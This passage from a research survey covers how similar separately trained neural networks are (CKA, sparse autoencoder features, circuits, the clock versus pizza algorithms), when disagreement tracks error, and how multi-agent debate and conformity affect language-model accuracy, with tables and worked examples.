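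Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design and that training makes the models less similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different image sets had similar early layers, and that these layers were much less similar to those of untrained networks. The two results are compatible because the first compares untrained networks with one another and the second compares them with trained ones. Since untrained models can score about as high, a raw CKA of 0.87 between two language models is not evidence that they learned the same thing.

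The largest difference in the table, between 0.875 and 0.274, is the hardest to interpret. Usama and Chang trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They placed the decision stage at the first layer where the probe did better than chance. They took the drop in CKA as evidence that models encode questions alike but produce answers differently. But elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

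A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. The researchers conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. But since the probe's gain was so small, there was little shared information to remove. The probe may also have detected that a problem was hard, which would help predict failure even if the models didn't use that information to work out the answer.

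All of these activations come from the end of the prompt, so "after the decision stage" means later layers at that point, not later text. The study did not record whether models with similar representations went on to write the same argument or different ones. The gap narrowed from 0.60 to 0.52 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but that measurement was also taken before the models wrote any reasoning. The results are evidence that models can represent a question similarly and answer it differently, but they are much weaker evidence about how the models reason.

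Usama and Chang recommend choosing a panel by comparing the models' behavior rather than their representations. CAPA and the other measures of shared errors compare behavior directly and don't require access to the weights.

### Features that recur and features that don't

CKA gives one number for a whole layer, so it doesn't show which concepts two models share. To identify those concepts, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is called a dictionary, and each direction is called a feature. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as trade tariffs.

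Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested how much a dictionary depends on the random seed used to train it. They trained dictionaries on text representations from Google's Gemini embedding model, then trained them again with another seed. They counted a feature as recurring if they could pair it with one in the new dictionary that pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7).

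| Features in the dictionary | Features that recurred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The experiment changed the dictionary's seed and kept Gemini's weights the same. The features that failed to recur therefore show how much dictionaries vary between seeds, and the experiment doesn't measure how much two training runs of Gemini would differ. In the larger dictionaries, a smaller share of features recurred, but many more recurred in total.

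Other settings matter at least as much. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds when each representation could use 64 features, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) followed 640 features from dictionaries for vision models. Depending on the setting, 50, 211 or 368 of them carried over to all four dictionaries trained with other seeds.

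Two dictionaries can cover the same information even when a feature in one is missing from the other. For example, one might divide dates by month and the other by season, so that few features match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises earlier work that suggests this. Dictionaries with different seeds contained substantially different features, but the features spanned similar spaces, and the unstable ones contributed little to reconstructing the activations.

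Peng and colleagues also compared two different models, Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron embedding model, using dictionaries of 131,072 features each. Directions in two models don't correspond, so the researchers matched features by whether the same texts activated them. About 11,000 features (8%) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) with at least 0.5. The matches included features for trigonometric half-angle identities and for comments in source code. These counts are minimums because the search considered only the most promising candidates for each feature.

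The low percentages don't show that the models have few concepts in common. Changing only the dictionary's random seed left 45% of features unmatched even in dictionaries a quarter of that size, although that test compared directions rather than activations. To separate the models' differences from the dictionaries', researchers could train several dictionaries for each model and look for features that recur in all of one model's dictionaries but in none of the other's. To find out whether a model uses a feature to reach its answer, they would need to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

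## Different internal mechanisms behind the same behaviour

One of the most informative ways to change a network's activations is a swap, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another.

### Swapping activations between two runs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a swap, called an interchange intervention, to GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model has to continue sentences like "Anna and Paul sat down, and Paul passed the salt to". The right continuation is Anna, the name that appears only once.

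The researchers run the model on this base sentence, then on a donor sentence in which Anna passes the salt, so the right continuation is Paul. They record the activations from the donor run. Then they run the base sentence again, but at the last word they replace the outputs of a few chosen components with those from the donor run. The rest of the network runs as usual. The swap succeeds if the model now gives Paul a higher probability than Anna, although Anna is the right continuation of the base sentence.

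The components in this experiment are attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. If the swap succeeds for most sentence pairs, the chosen heads carry the information that determines which name the model outputs. If they held information about the names that later layers didn't use, the swap would have no effect, though a similarity score or a probe could still detect it.

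A successful swap shows where the answer passes through the network, but not how the network computed it. Heads in late layers may only pass on a result from earlier ones. To identify the method, researchers also need a hypothesis about the calculation and a prediction that would fail if the network used a different method.

### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how small networks trained on modular addition compute their answers. Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. The networks worked with 59 numbers instead of 12 and usually represented them as points on circles.

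The clock method adds angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two points.

The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, at the opposite end of the same line. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. This method needs only averages and absolute values, which are easier for the network to compute than products.

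| Sum on a 12-hour dial | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 30° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because all such pairs have the same midpoint, the centre. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints so close to the centre that the network can easily confuse them. The methods therefore give different scores to a candidate answer c:

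clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Only the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network whose attention heads weighted all inputs equally with one that learned its attention weights. When they restricted the equal-weight network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula about 75%. Its accuracy also fell to zero for certain distances between a and b, as the pizza method predicts, while the accuracy of the network with learned weights did not depend on that distance.

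The intact networks use several circles with different spacings, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. With one circle, the equal-weight network got 32.8% of sums right. With three, it got 91.4% right and the other network got all of them right.

Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons that worked with the same circle and examined each group's inputs. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, and the inputs filled a disc when plotted. The pizza method produces a disc because midpoints lie inside the circle, whereas the clock method would leave the points on the rim. They conclude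 that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that both methods carry out the same, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the answer is the candidate that best fits all the groups. McCracken and colleagues compare the two methods to one search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures.

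The dispute is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Networks can share the abstract procedure and still combine a and b differently within each circle. A similar disc at one stage also doesn't by itself explain why, with a single circle, only one network failed at certain distances. For someone comparing answers, a difference in method matters only if it makes the networks fail on different questions. Here, the extra circles make up for most of the failures, so even a real difference in method may rarely affect an answer.

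### Circuits of different sizes

He and colleagues measured how many components a network needs. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

In the swap test, a network might read 110 as the base and 100 as the donor, and then continue with 010, so that the full base sequence has three 1s and the full donor sequence has two. After the first three digits of the base, the researchers replace the activations of some hidden units with those from the donor. If the network then outputs "even", those units carried the running count. The researchers tried every subset of the six hidden units and defined the circuit size as the size of the smallest subset that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

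The sentence test covered GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, which Stanford researchers had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. For each model, the table shows the success rate of the best set of attention heads of each size, chosen from the model's 14 most influential heads.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
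|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |

The five models that differ only in seed all need two heads at the 90% threshold, but two of them need a third at 95%. This is weak evidence of different mechanisms, since the difference appears only when the threshold moves by five points. The pairs of heads are also in similar places, with four models using layers 8 and 10 and the other using layers 8 and 9. In one model, the circuit size at 95% went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

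GPT-2 small differs much more, because no pair of its heads succeeds even half the time. In newer models, circuit size does not consistently increase with model size either. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled the capitals of countries with almost perfect accuracy, but at the 90% threshold the 1.5-billion-weight model needed two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each needed three.

Measurement error can also create false differences. When the best set of heads was half a percentage point below the threshold, a test on 100 sentence pairs wrongly put at least one set above it 38% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, this still happened 16% of the time.

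### Claims that no number of input-output trials can settle

He and colleagues also worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false and find the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real network. D* is the average information per trial that distinguishes the two, with the best choice of trials. To establish the claim with error probability α, an experiment needs on average at least

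ln(1/α) / D*

trials. For an error probability of 5%, the numerator is about 3, so a claim with D* = 0.01 needs at least 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

The researchers built two networks that behave identically but work differently inside. In one, four noisy units feed signals back to one another, while in the other the signal passes along a chain without feedback. When the researchers set the input of each network and read its output two steps later, every output has exactly the same probability in both. Each trial is therefore equally likely under either mechanism, so even a million trials don't change the odds between them. Recording one unit inside the network distinguishes the mechanisms at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

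The researchers prove that, for any delay they choose, every network with feedback has such a twin without feedback. But the two networks match only at that delay, and another measurement can still tell them apart.

Two deterministic networks that compute the same function make the same mistakes, even if their internal mechanisms differ. A second mechanism is therefore useful as a check only if it leads to a different answer on some question that the first gets wrong.

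### Circuits that look different and do the same work

Even a large structural difference between circuits may come from how researchers searched for them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models, which are small open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each model saw a series of unrelated words, then the start of the series again, and had to copy the word that had come next the first time. For example, after A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the correct next word is D.

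The researchers used a standard automated method that removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. They ran it separately on four groups of words, from rarer to more common, and on a mixture. Three runs per condition produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed considerably, but in the largest model most of the variation came from the search itself. Two circuits from different word groups shared on average 36.6% of the connections that appeared in either, only slightly less than the 38.5% shared by two circuits from the same group.

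Three tests suggest that the circuits perform the same function. First, the researchers added the connections found for only one word group to those found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that group and by 73.3 points on the others. Second, in all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that those found in all five lacked. Third, the researchers swapped the model's activations at the last word between sequences from different groups. In the four larger models, the output matched the sequence that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, and swaps between groups worked as well as swaps within a group.

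In the largest model, however, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. In a second task, matching verbs to subjects, the gap reversed in four of the five models.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have found a real one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and use a memorised table when given another. In six models, switching off different components disabled each rule separately. The same search then found a circuit for each rule. The two circuits shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule,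 and the connections specific to one rule did nothing for the other.

The comparisons between word groups show that researchers can't infer a different mechanism from a different circuit diagram. All of these comparisons were within a single model, so they aren't evidence that separately trained models share a mechanism. In their recurrent networks, He and colleagues avoided the search problem by testing every set of units, but their circuit sizes still depend on a threshold.

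Two models should count as having different mechanisms only if the structural difference between their circuits is larger than the difference between repeated searches in one model, and remains when researchers change the threshold or the way they switch components off. Researchers also need to show that one circuit cannot replace the other. Testing this between models requires a learned mapping between their activations, as in model stitching, and a sufficiently flexible mapping could do part of the computation itself.

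Someone relying on agreement gets the most useful evidence from inputs on which the proposed mechanisms should give different answers. For the clock and pizza methods, those inputs are nearly opposite numbers.

### Equal scores from different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found such inputs for BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They trained 100 copies of it on the same kind of sentence pairs that Kohli's judges labelled. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

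On new examples of the same kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match would conclude that it does. On sentences with the subject and object swapped in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

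Two copies that always followed the word-matching rule would agree on all these sentence pairs and be wrong on every one. A copy at 0% and one at 66% would disagree on about two thirds of them. The agreement rate on the ordinary test would not reveal either pattern. Most of the variation came from one category, in which the second sentence rearranges the first one's words. The copies performed fairly consistently on the other five main categories.

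The scores appear to differ because the copies used different rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of copies that used sentence structure and another that used something close to word matching. It also reports that Juneja and colleagues (2022) found essentially the same two groups when they sorted the copies by whether gradual changes to the weights could turn one copy into another without performance getting much worse along the way.

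D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) generalised the point in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently in use. Their examples include medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and language.

A larger experiment shows the same problem in pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that were pretrained with different starting weights and data order, but were otherwise identical, and then fine-tuned on the same task. The median model reached 89% accuracy on examples like those used in fine-tuning, but only 15 of the 278 reached the top two grades on examples of a different kind.

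Pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, did not distinguish those 15 from the rest. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15, about as many as a random choice would give. Models that never generalised fitted the further training as well as those that did.

Other evidence suggests that greater size makes models from different seeds more alike in ordinary use. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much such models differ in the probabilities they give to the next word. During training, the differences shrank, grew and then slowly shrank again. In the last phase, larger models converged faster, while the smallest never converged again. Models converged more reliably on frequent words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words.

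This doesn't contradict the 278-model experiment, because models can predict ordinary text similarly and still respond differently to further training. The experiment's results also leave the most room for difference in content words, on which a factual answer often depends. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released 45 new training runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), with nine seeds at each of five model sizes, so that others can study such variation. They identified some outlier runs, but their largest model has only 410 million weights, so it remains uncertain how much the seed matters in the largest current models.

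### When disagreement equals error

If seeds lead to different mistakes, comparing two runs might show how often each is wrong. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that it often does. They trained pairs of image classifiers and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images, which requires no answer key. This disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but it was close to the error rate itself. The table gives their averages for classifiers trained on 10,000 images from ten classes.

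| What differed between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% |

They prove that the average rates are equal if the runs are calibrated as a group. Runs are calibrated as a group if, when a fraction q of all possible runs gives an image a certain label, that label is right for a fraction q of such images.

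Suppose 80% of runs label each of 100 images "cat" and 20% label it "dog". If the group is calibrated, 80 of the images show cats and 20 show dogs. A single run mislabels 20% of the cats, which is 16 images, and 80% of the dogs, which is another 16, so its error rate is 32%. Two runs disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If the share of runs that label each image "cat" is q, both rates are 2q(1 − q).

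Even when the equality holds, a shared answer can be less reliable than it seems. Suppose two runs each get 20% of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong and disagree on 20%. Exactly one run is wrong in each disagreement, so the disagreements account for 20 of their 40 combined mistakes. The other 20 come from 10 questions that both get wrong. They agree on 80 questions, so 12.5% of their shared answers are wrong. If their errors were independent, 5.9% would be wrong.

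Calibration also requires an answer to be right whenever all possible runs give it, and shared mistakes break this condition. The BERT copies had an error rate of about 16%, but an average pair disagreed on only 6.9% of examples. Both members of that pair must therefore have given the same wrong label on at least 9% of examples, so about a tenth or more of their shared answers were wrong. All 100 copies were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, although McCoy and colleagues think some of the dataset's labels for those examples are themselves mistaken.

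The proof also covers repeated samples from one model. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, two samples disagree as often as a single sample is wrong. But the GPT-4.1 samples that Ding analysed were far from calibrated on hard science questions. When at least 80% of them gave the same answer, that answer was right only 52% of the time, so counting disagreements would have greatly underestimated the errors.

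Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration requires knowing the correct answers, which removes the method's main advantage. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) makes the same objection and adds that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, and worse still when the test images come from a different source. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the equality roughly held for pretrained classifiers under most changes of image style, but not from photographs to cartoons or sketches.

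*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a related method for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data without an answer key for that data. It compares many networks on familiar and unfamiliar data. When their accuracies on the two sets fall along a straight line, the agreement rates between pairs of networks often fall along a line with nearly the same slope and position. Researchers can therefore use the agreement line to predict accuracy on the unfamiliar data. The paper reports this pattern in many networks but does not claim that it always holds.

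Models that start from the same pretrained weights may be too alike for their agreement to predict performance. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that, among ways of varying the further training, only starting the final layer from different random weights reliably produced the agreement-on-the-line pattern. Models pretrained on different data could also show it.

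Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use disagreement between language models to check individual answers. They run one model's answer through a second model and measure either how improbable the text is under the second model or how uncertain that model's predictions are. Both measures identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did, on general knowledge, factual recall and mathematics. They can still miss a falsehood that both models have learned.

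## Agreement after debate, and models judging models

In Gorbett and Jana's check, the second model reads an answer the first has written. The same happens when models debate a question, or when one model judges another. One model's answer can then influence the other model, which affects how much their agreement is worth.

### Two procedures called debate

Irving and colleagues proposed a contest in which two models argue in front of a judge, and each tries to win by exposing flaws in the other's case. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) contains prompts for a version in which the debaters argue about errors in a model's response. Each debater gets an answer to defend and instructions to provide decisive tests, such as a counterexample. The judge sees only the arguments, not the debaters' private reasoning.

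The procedure works only if the judge can recognise a good refutation. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one model calmly stated a true answer and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge, also a language model, often chose the false answer with high confidence.

In Du and colleagues' procedure, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, then a vote decides the final answer. No copy is assigned to find flaws. The copies often converge, but the exchange itself can produce that agreement.

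In the earlier example, two models with independent errors are each right on 80% of four-option questions. When they answer separately, they agree on 65.3% of questions, and 98.0% of their shared answers are right. Suppose they then read each other's answers, and whenever they differ, one of them, picked at random, adopts the other's answer. They now agree on every question, but their shared answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as either model alone. On the questions where they first differed, it is right 46% of the time. Only someone who kept the first answers could tell those questions from the ones the models agreed on from the start.

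The value of the exchange depends on whether right answers persuade more often than wrong ones. If a model with the right answer persuaded the other model 75% of the time, the shared answer would be right 88% of the time. That is better than one model alone, but well below the 98.0% for shared answers the models reached separately.

### Why an exchange may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that right answers have no such advantage in this kind of debate. In their mathematical model, each agent holds points for each possible answer and chooses an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the agent's points. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

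Suppose five agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of them answer correctly. That brings the points to 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. In general, if S is the number of points an agent has, N the number of agents and p the probability of a right answer, the expected probability after a round is

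(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p.

If all five agents in a debate happen to be right in the first round, the probability rises to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.3. But the average over many debates stays at 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Voting improves accuracy in this example. A majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of exchange, this falls to 66.7%. The exchange leaves each agent's average accuracy unchanged, but all five agents have added the same points, so their errors are more correlated.

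The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. This condition holds when identical agents all see one another's answers, but it can fail when they are arranged in a line or a ring. The proof also treats each argument as only a vote for its answer, so a careful derivation counts the same as a lucky guess.

Choi and colleagues tested debate among five copies of a small 2024 model on seven sets of questions. They tried nine set-ups that varied which answers each copy saw and the number of rounds.

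| Average accuracy over seven question sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from two sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems. On the other five sets, the best debate set-up averaged 70.3% and the vote averaged 69.1%. For Llama, the vote also led on those five sets. With three copies of GPT-4, debate and voting scored within about 1.5 percentage points of each other on four sets.

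The average accuracy of individual agents mostly changed little from round to round, as the theory predicts. One of the exceptions was Qwen, whose average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds.

Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation for some of debate's gains in earlier studies. When they extracted final answers from the text with an earlier study's method, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and the vote scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to write answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%. Part of debate's apparent advantage may have come from software that failed to extract correct answers.

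The researchers then changed the rules to favour right answers. In one version, an agent that gave a right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average to as much as 83.6%, but it requires an answer key. A practical version used the majority answer in place of the right one, and in 30% of cases an agent adopted it. Qwen's best average with this rule was 76.3%, almost the same as the vote without debate.

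### When right answers can win

Other researchers have kept the mathematics but questioned the assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote under different assumptions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for each agent's critique of the arguments it reads. If training makes that critique favour the right answer, the agents' belief in that answer rises on average.

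The most direct evidence against treating arguments as nothing more than votes comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*. They took arguments for right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answers, matched the arguments in length, and measured how each one changed a model's probabilities. With two small models (Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B) and two question sets, the model always favoured the right answer more after reading the argument for it than after reading the argument for a wrong one. The models were responding to the arguments' content, which Choi and colleagues' model ignores.

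Debate can still do harm overall. Zhao and colleagues divide its gain over the first vote into three parts:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L.

V is the share of questions that the vote gets right. H is the share that the vote gets wrong although at least one agent was right, and M is the share that no agent got right. Debate corrects the answer on a fraction R of the H questions and a fraction I of the M questions, but turns the right answer into a wrong one on a fraction L of the V questions.

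Suppose V is 75%, H is 10% and M is 15%. If debate recovers 40% of the H questions, solves 5% of the M questions and spoils 3% of the V questions, accuracy rises by 4 + 0.75 − 2.25 = 2.5 percentage points. If it spoils 7% of the V questions instead, accuracy falls by 0.5 points. When the vote is usually right, a low rate of spoiled answers can cancel a much higher rate of recovery.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary debate scored higher than a vote among 20 samples, averaged over eight question sets. Debate scored 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo3-7B. But 2.5 points of Qwen's 3.2-point gain came from a single set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%.

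The researchers also checked whether the debate itself helped or only the final step, which combined a vote with a judge. That step gave 76.5% accuracy on the first answers and 78.5% after three rounds of debate, so the debate added about two points. However, with OLMo on the MATH-500 problems, debate lowered accuracy even though there were correct minority answers it could have recovered.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two other changes. They sampled ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most, which raised the share of debates with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained the models to state calibrated confidence and to consider each other's. They prove that belief in the right answer then rises on average if more confident answers are more often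 right.

With both changes, Qwen scored 36.1% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 33.5% for a vote, and Llama scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0%. But models trained to combine answers without using confidence scored almost as well, at 35.3% for Qwen and 35.0% for Llama. Most of the gain may therefore come from training the models to use one another's answers rather than from using confidence.

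### Following the group and thinking again

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks it again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the influence of other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

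| Second round | Accuracy of single agents on disputed questions | Accuracy of the vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsider alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| See others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| See others' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Reading the others' reasoning made individual agents more accurate, but their majority vote was no more accurate than when the agents reconsidered alone. Relative to that baseline, 107 majority answers changed from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

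When the agents reconsidered alone, they changed their answers 37% of the time. Of those that kept their answers, 29% switched to another agent's answer once they saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 were corrections, 295 were new errors and 316 were moves from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 switches happened only when the agents could read the reasoning, and these included slightly more new errors (166) than corrections (146).

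About half of the agents that stuck alone to a wrong answer had no right answer to adopt, because no other agent had given one. Accuracy also depended heavily on how many of the other agents were right. When the researchers constructed the answers of the four other agents, accuracy was 5.6% if none of them was right, 14.0% if one was, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were.

Three models were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer when it came with a specific, plausible argument. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted another agent's wrong answer 64% of the time when the agent only stated it, and 87% of the time when the agent gave a plausible but wrong argument for it. Adding the argument raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates don't apply to ordinary debates.

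Hao and colleagues told the most conformist agents to be more independent. This prevented corrections as well as new errors, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

Wynn and colleagues had different models debate, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten groups of three. After two rounds of debate, the vote was less accurate in all ten groups on commonsense questions, in seven on MMLU's mixed subjects, and in four on GSM8K. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on MMLU in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents. Many of the other changes were small compared with the uncertainty from testing 100 questions at a time.

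More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the number of right answers the agents abandoned.

Debate did help some groups. With one agent from each model, it raised accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K. A group of one GPT-4o mini agent and two Llama agents improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate between agents playing different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote. Mixing models or roles can help, but the largest drop in accuracy that Wynn and colleagues found was also in a mixed group.

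### More agreement and lower accuracy

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with self-correction, in which each agent revises its own answer without seeing the others'. They used ten copies of a small model and three rounds. The table shows the accuracy of the final vote and the average share of agents that gave the most common answer.

| Model and question set | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction | Agreement, debate | Agreement, self-correction |
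|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed subjects | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, mixed subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed subjects | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

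Self-correction was more accurate than debate in all six comparisons, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. In the four comparisons with Qwen and Llama, debate produced more agreement, so someone who used agreement to choose between the two methods would have picked the less accurate one. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Ministral failed differently on the mathematics problems. Its agents agreed less after debate and abandoned 70% of their right answers from one round to the next. At least one agent had the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the right answer won the vote on only 20.7%.

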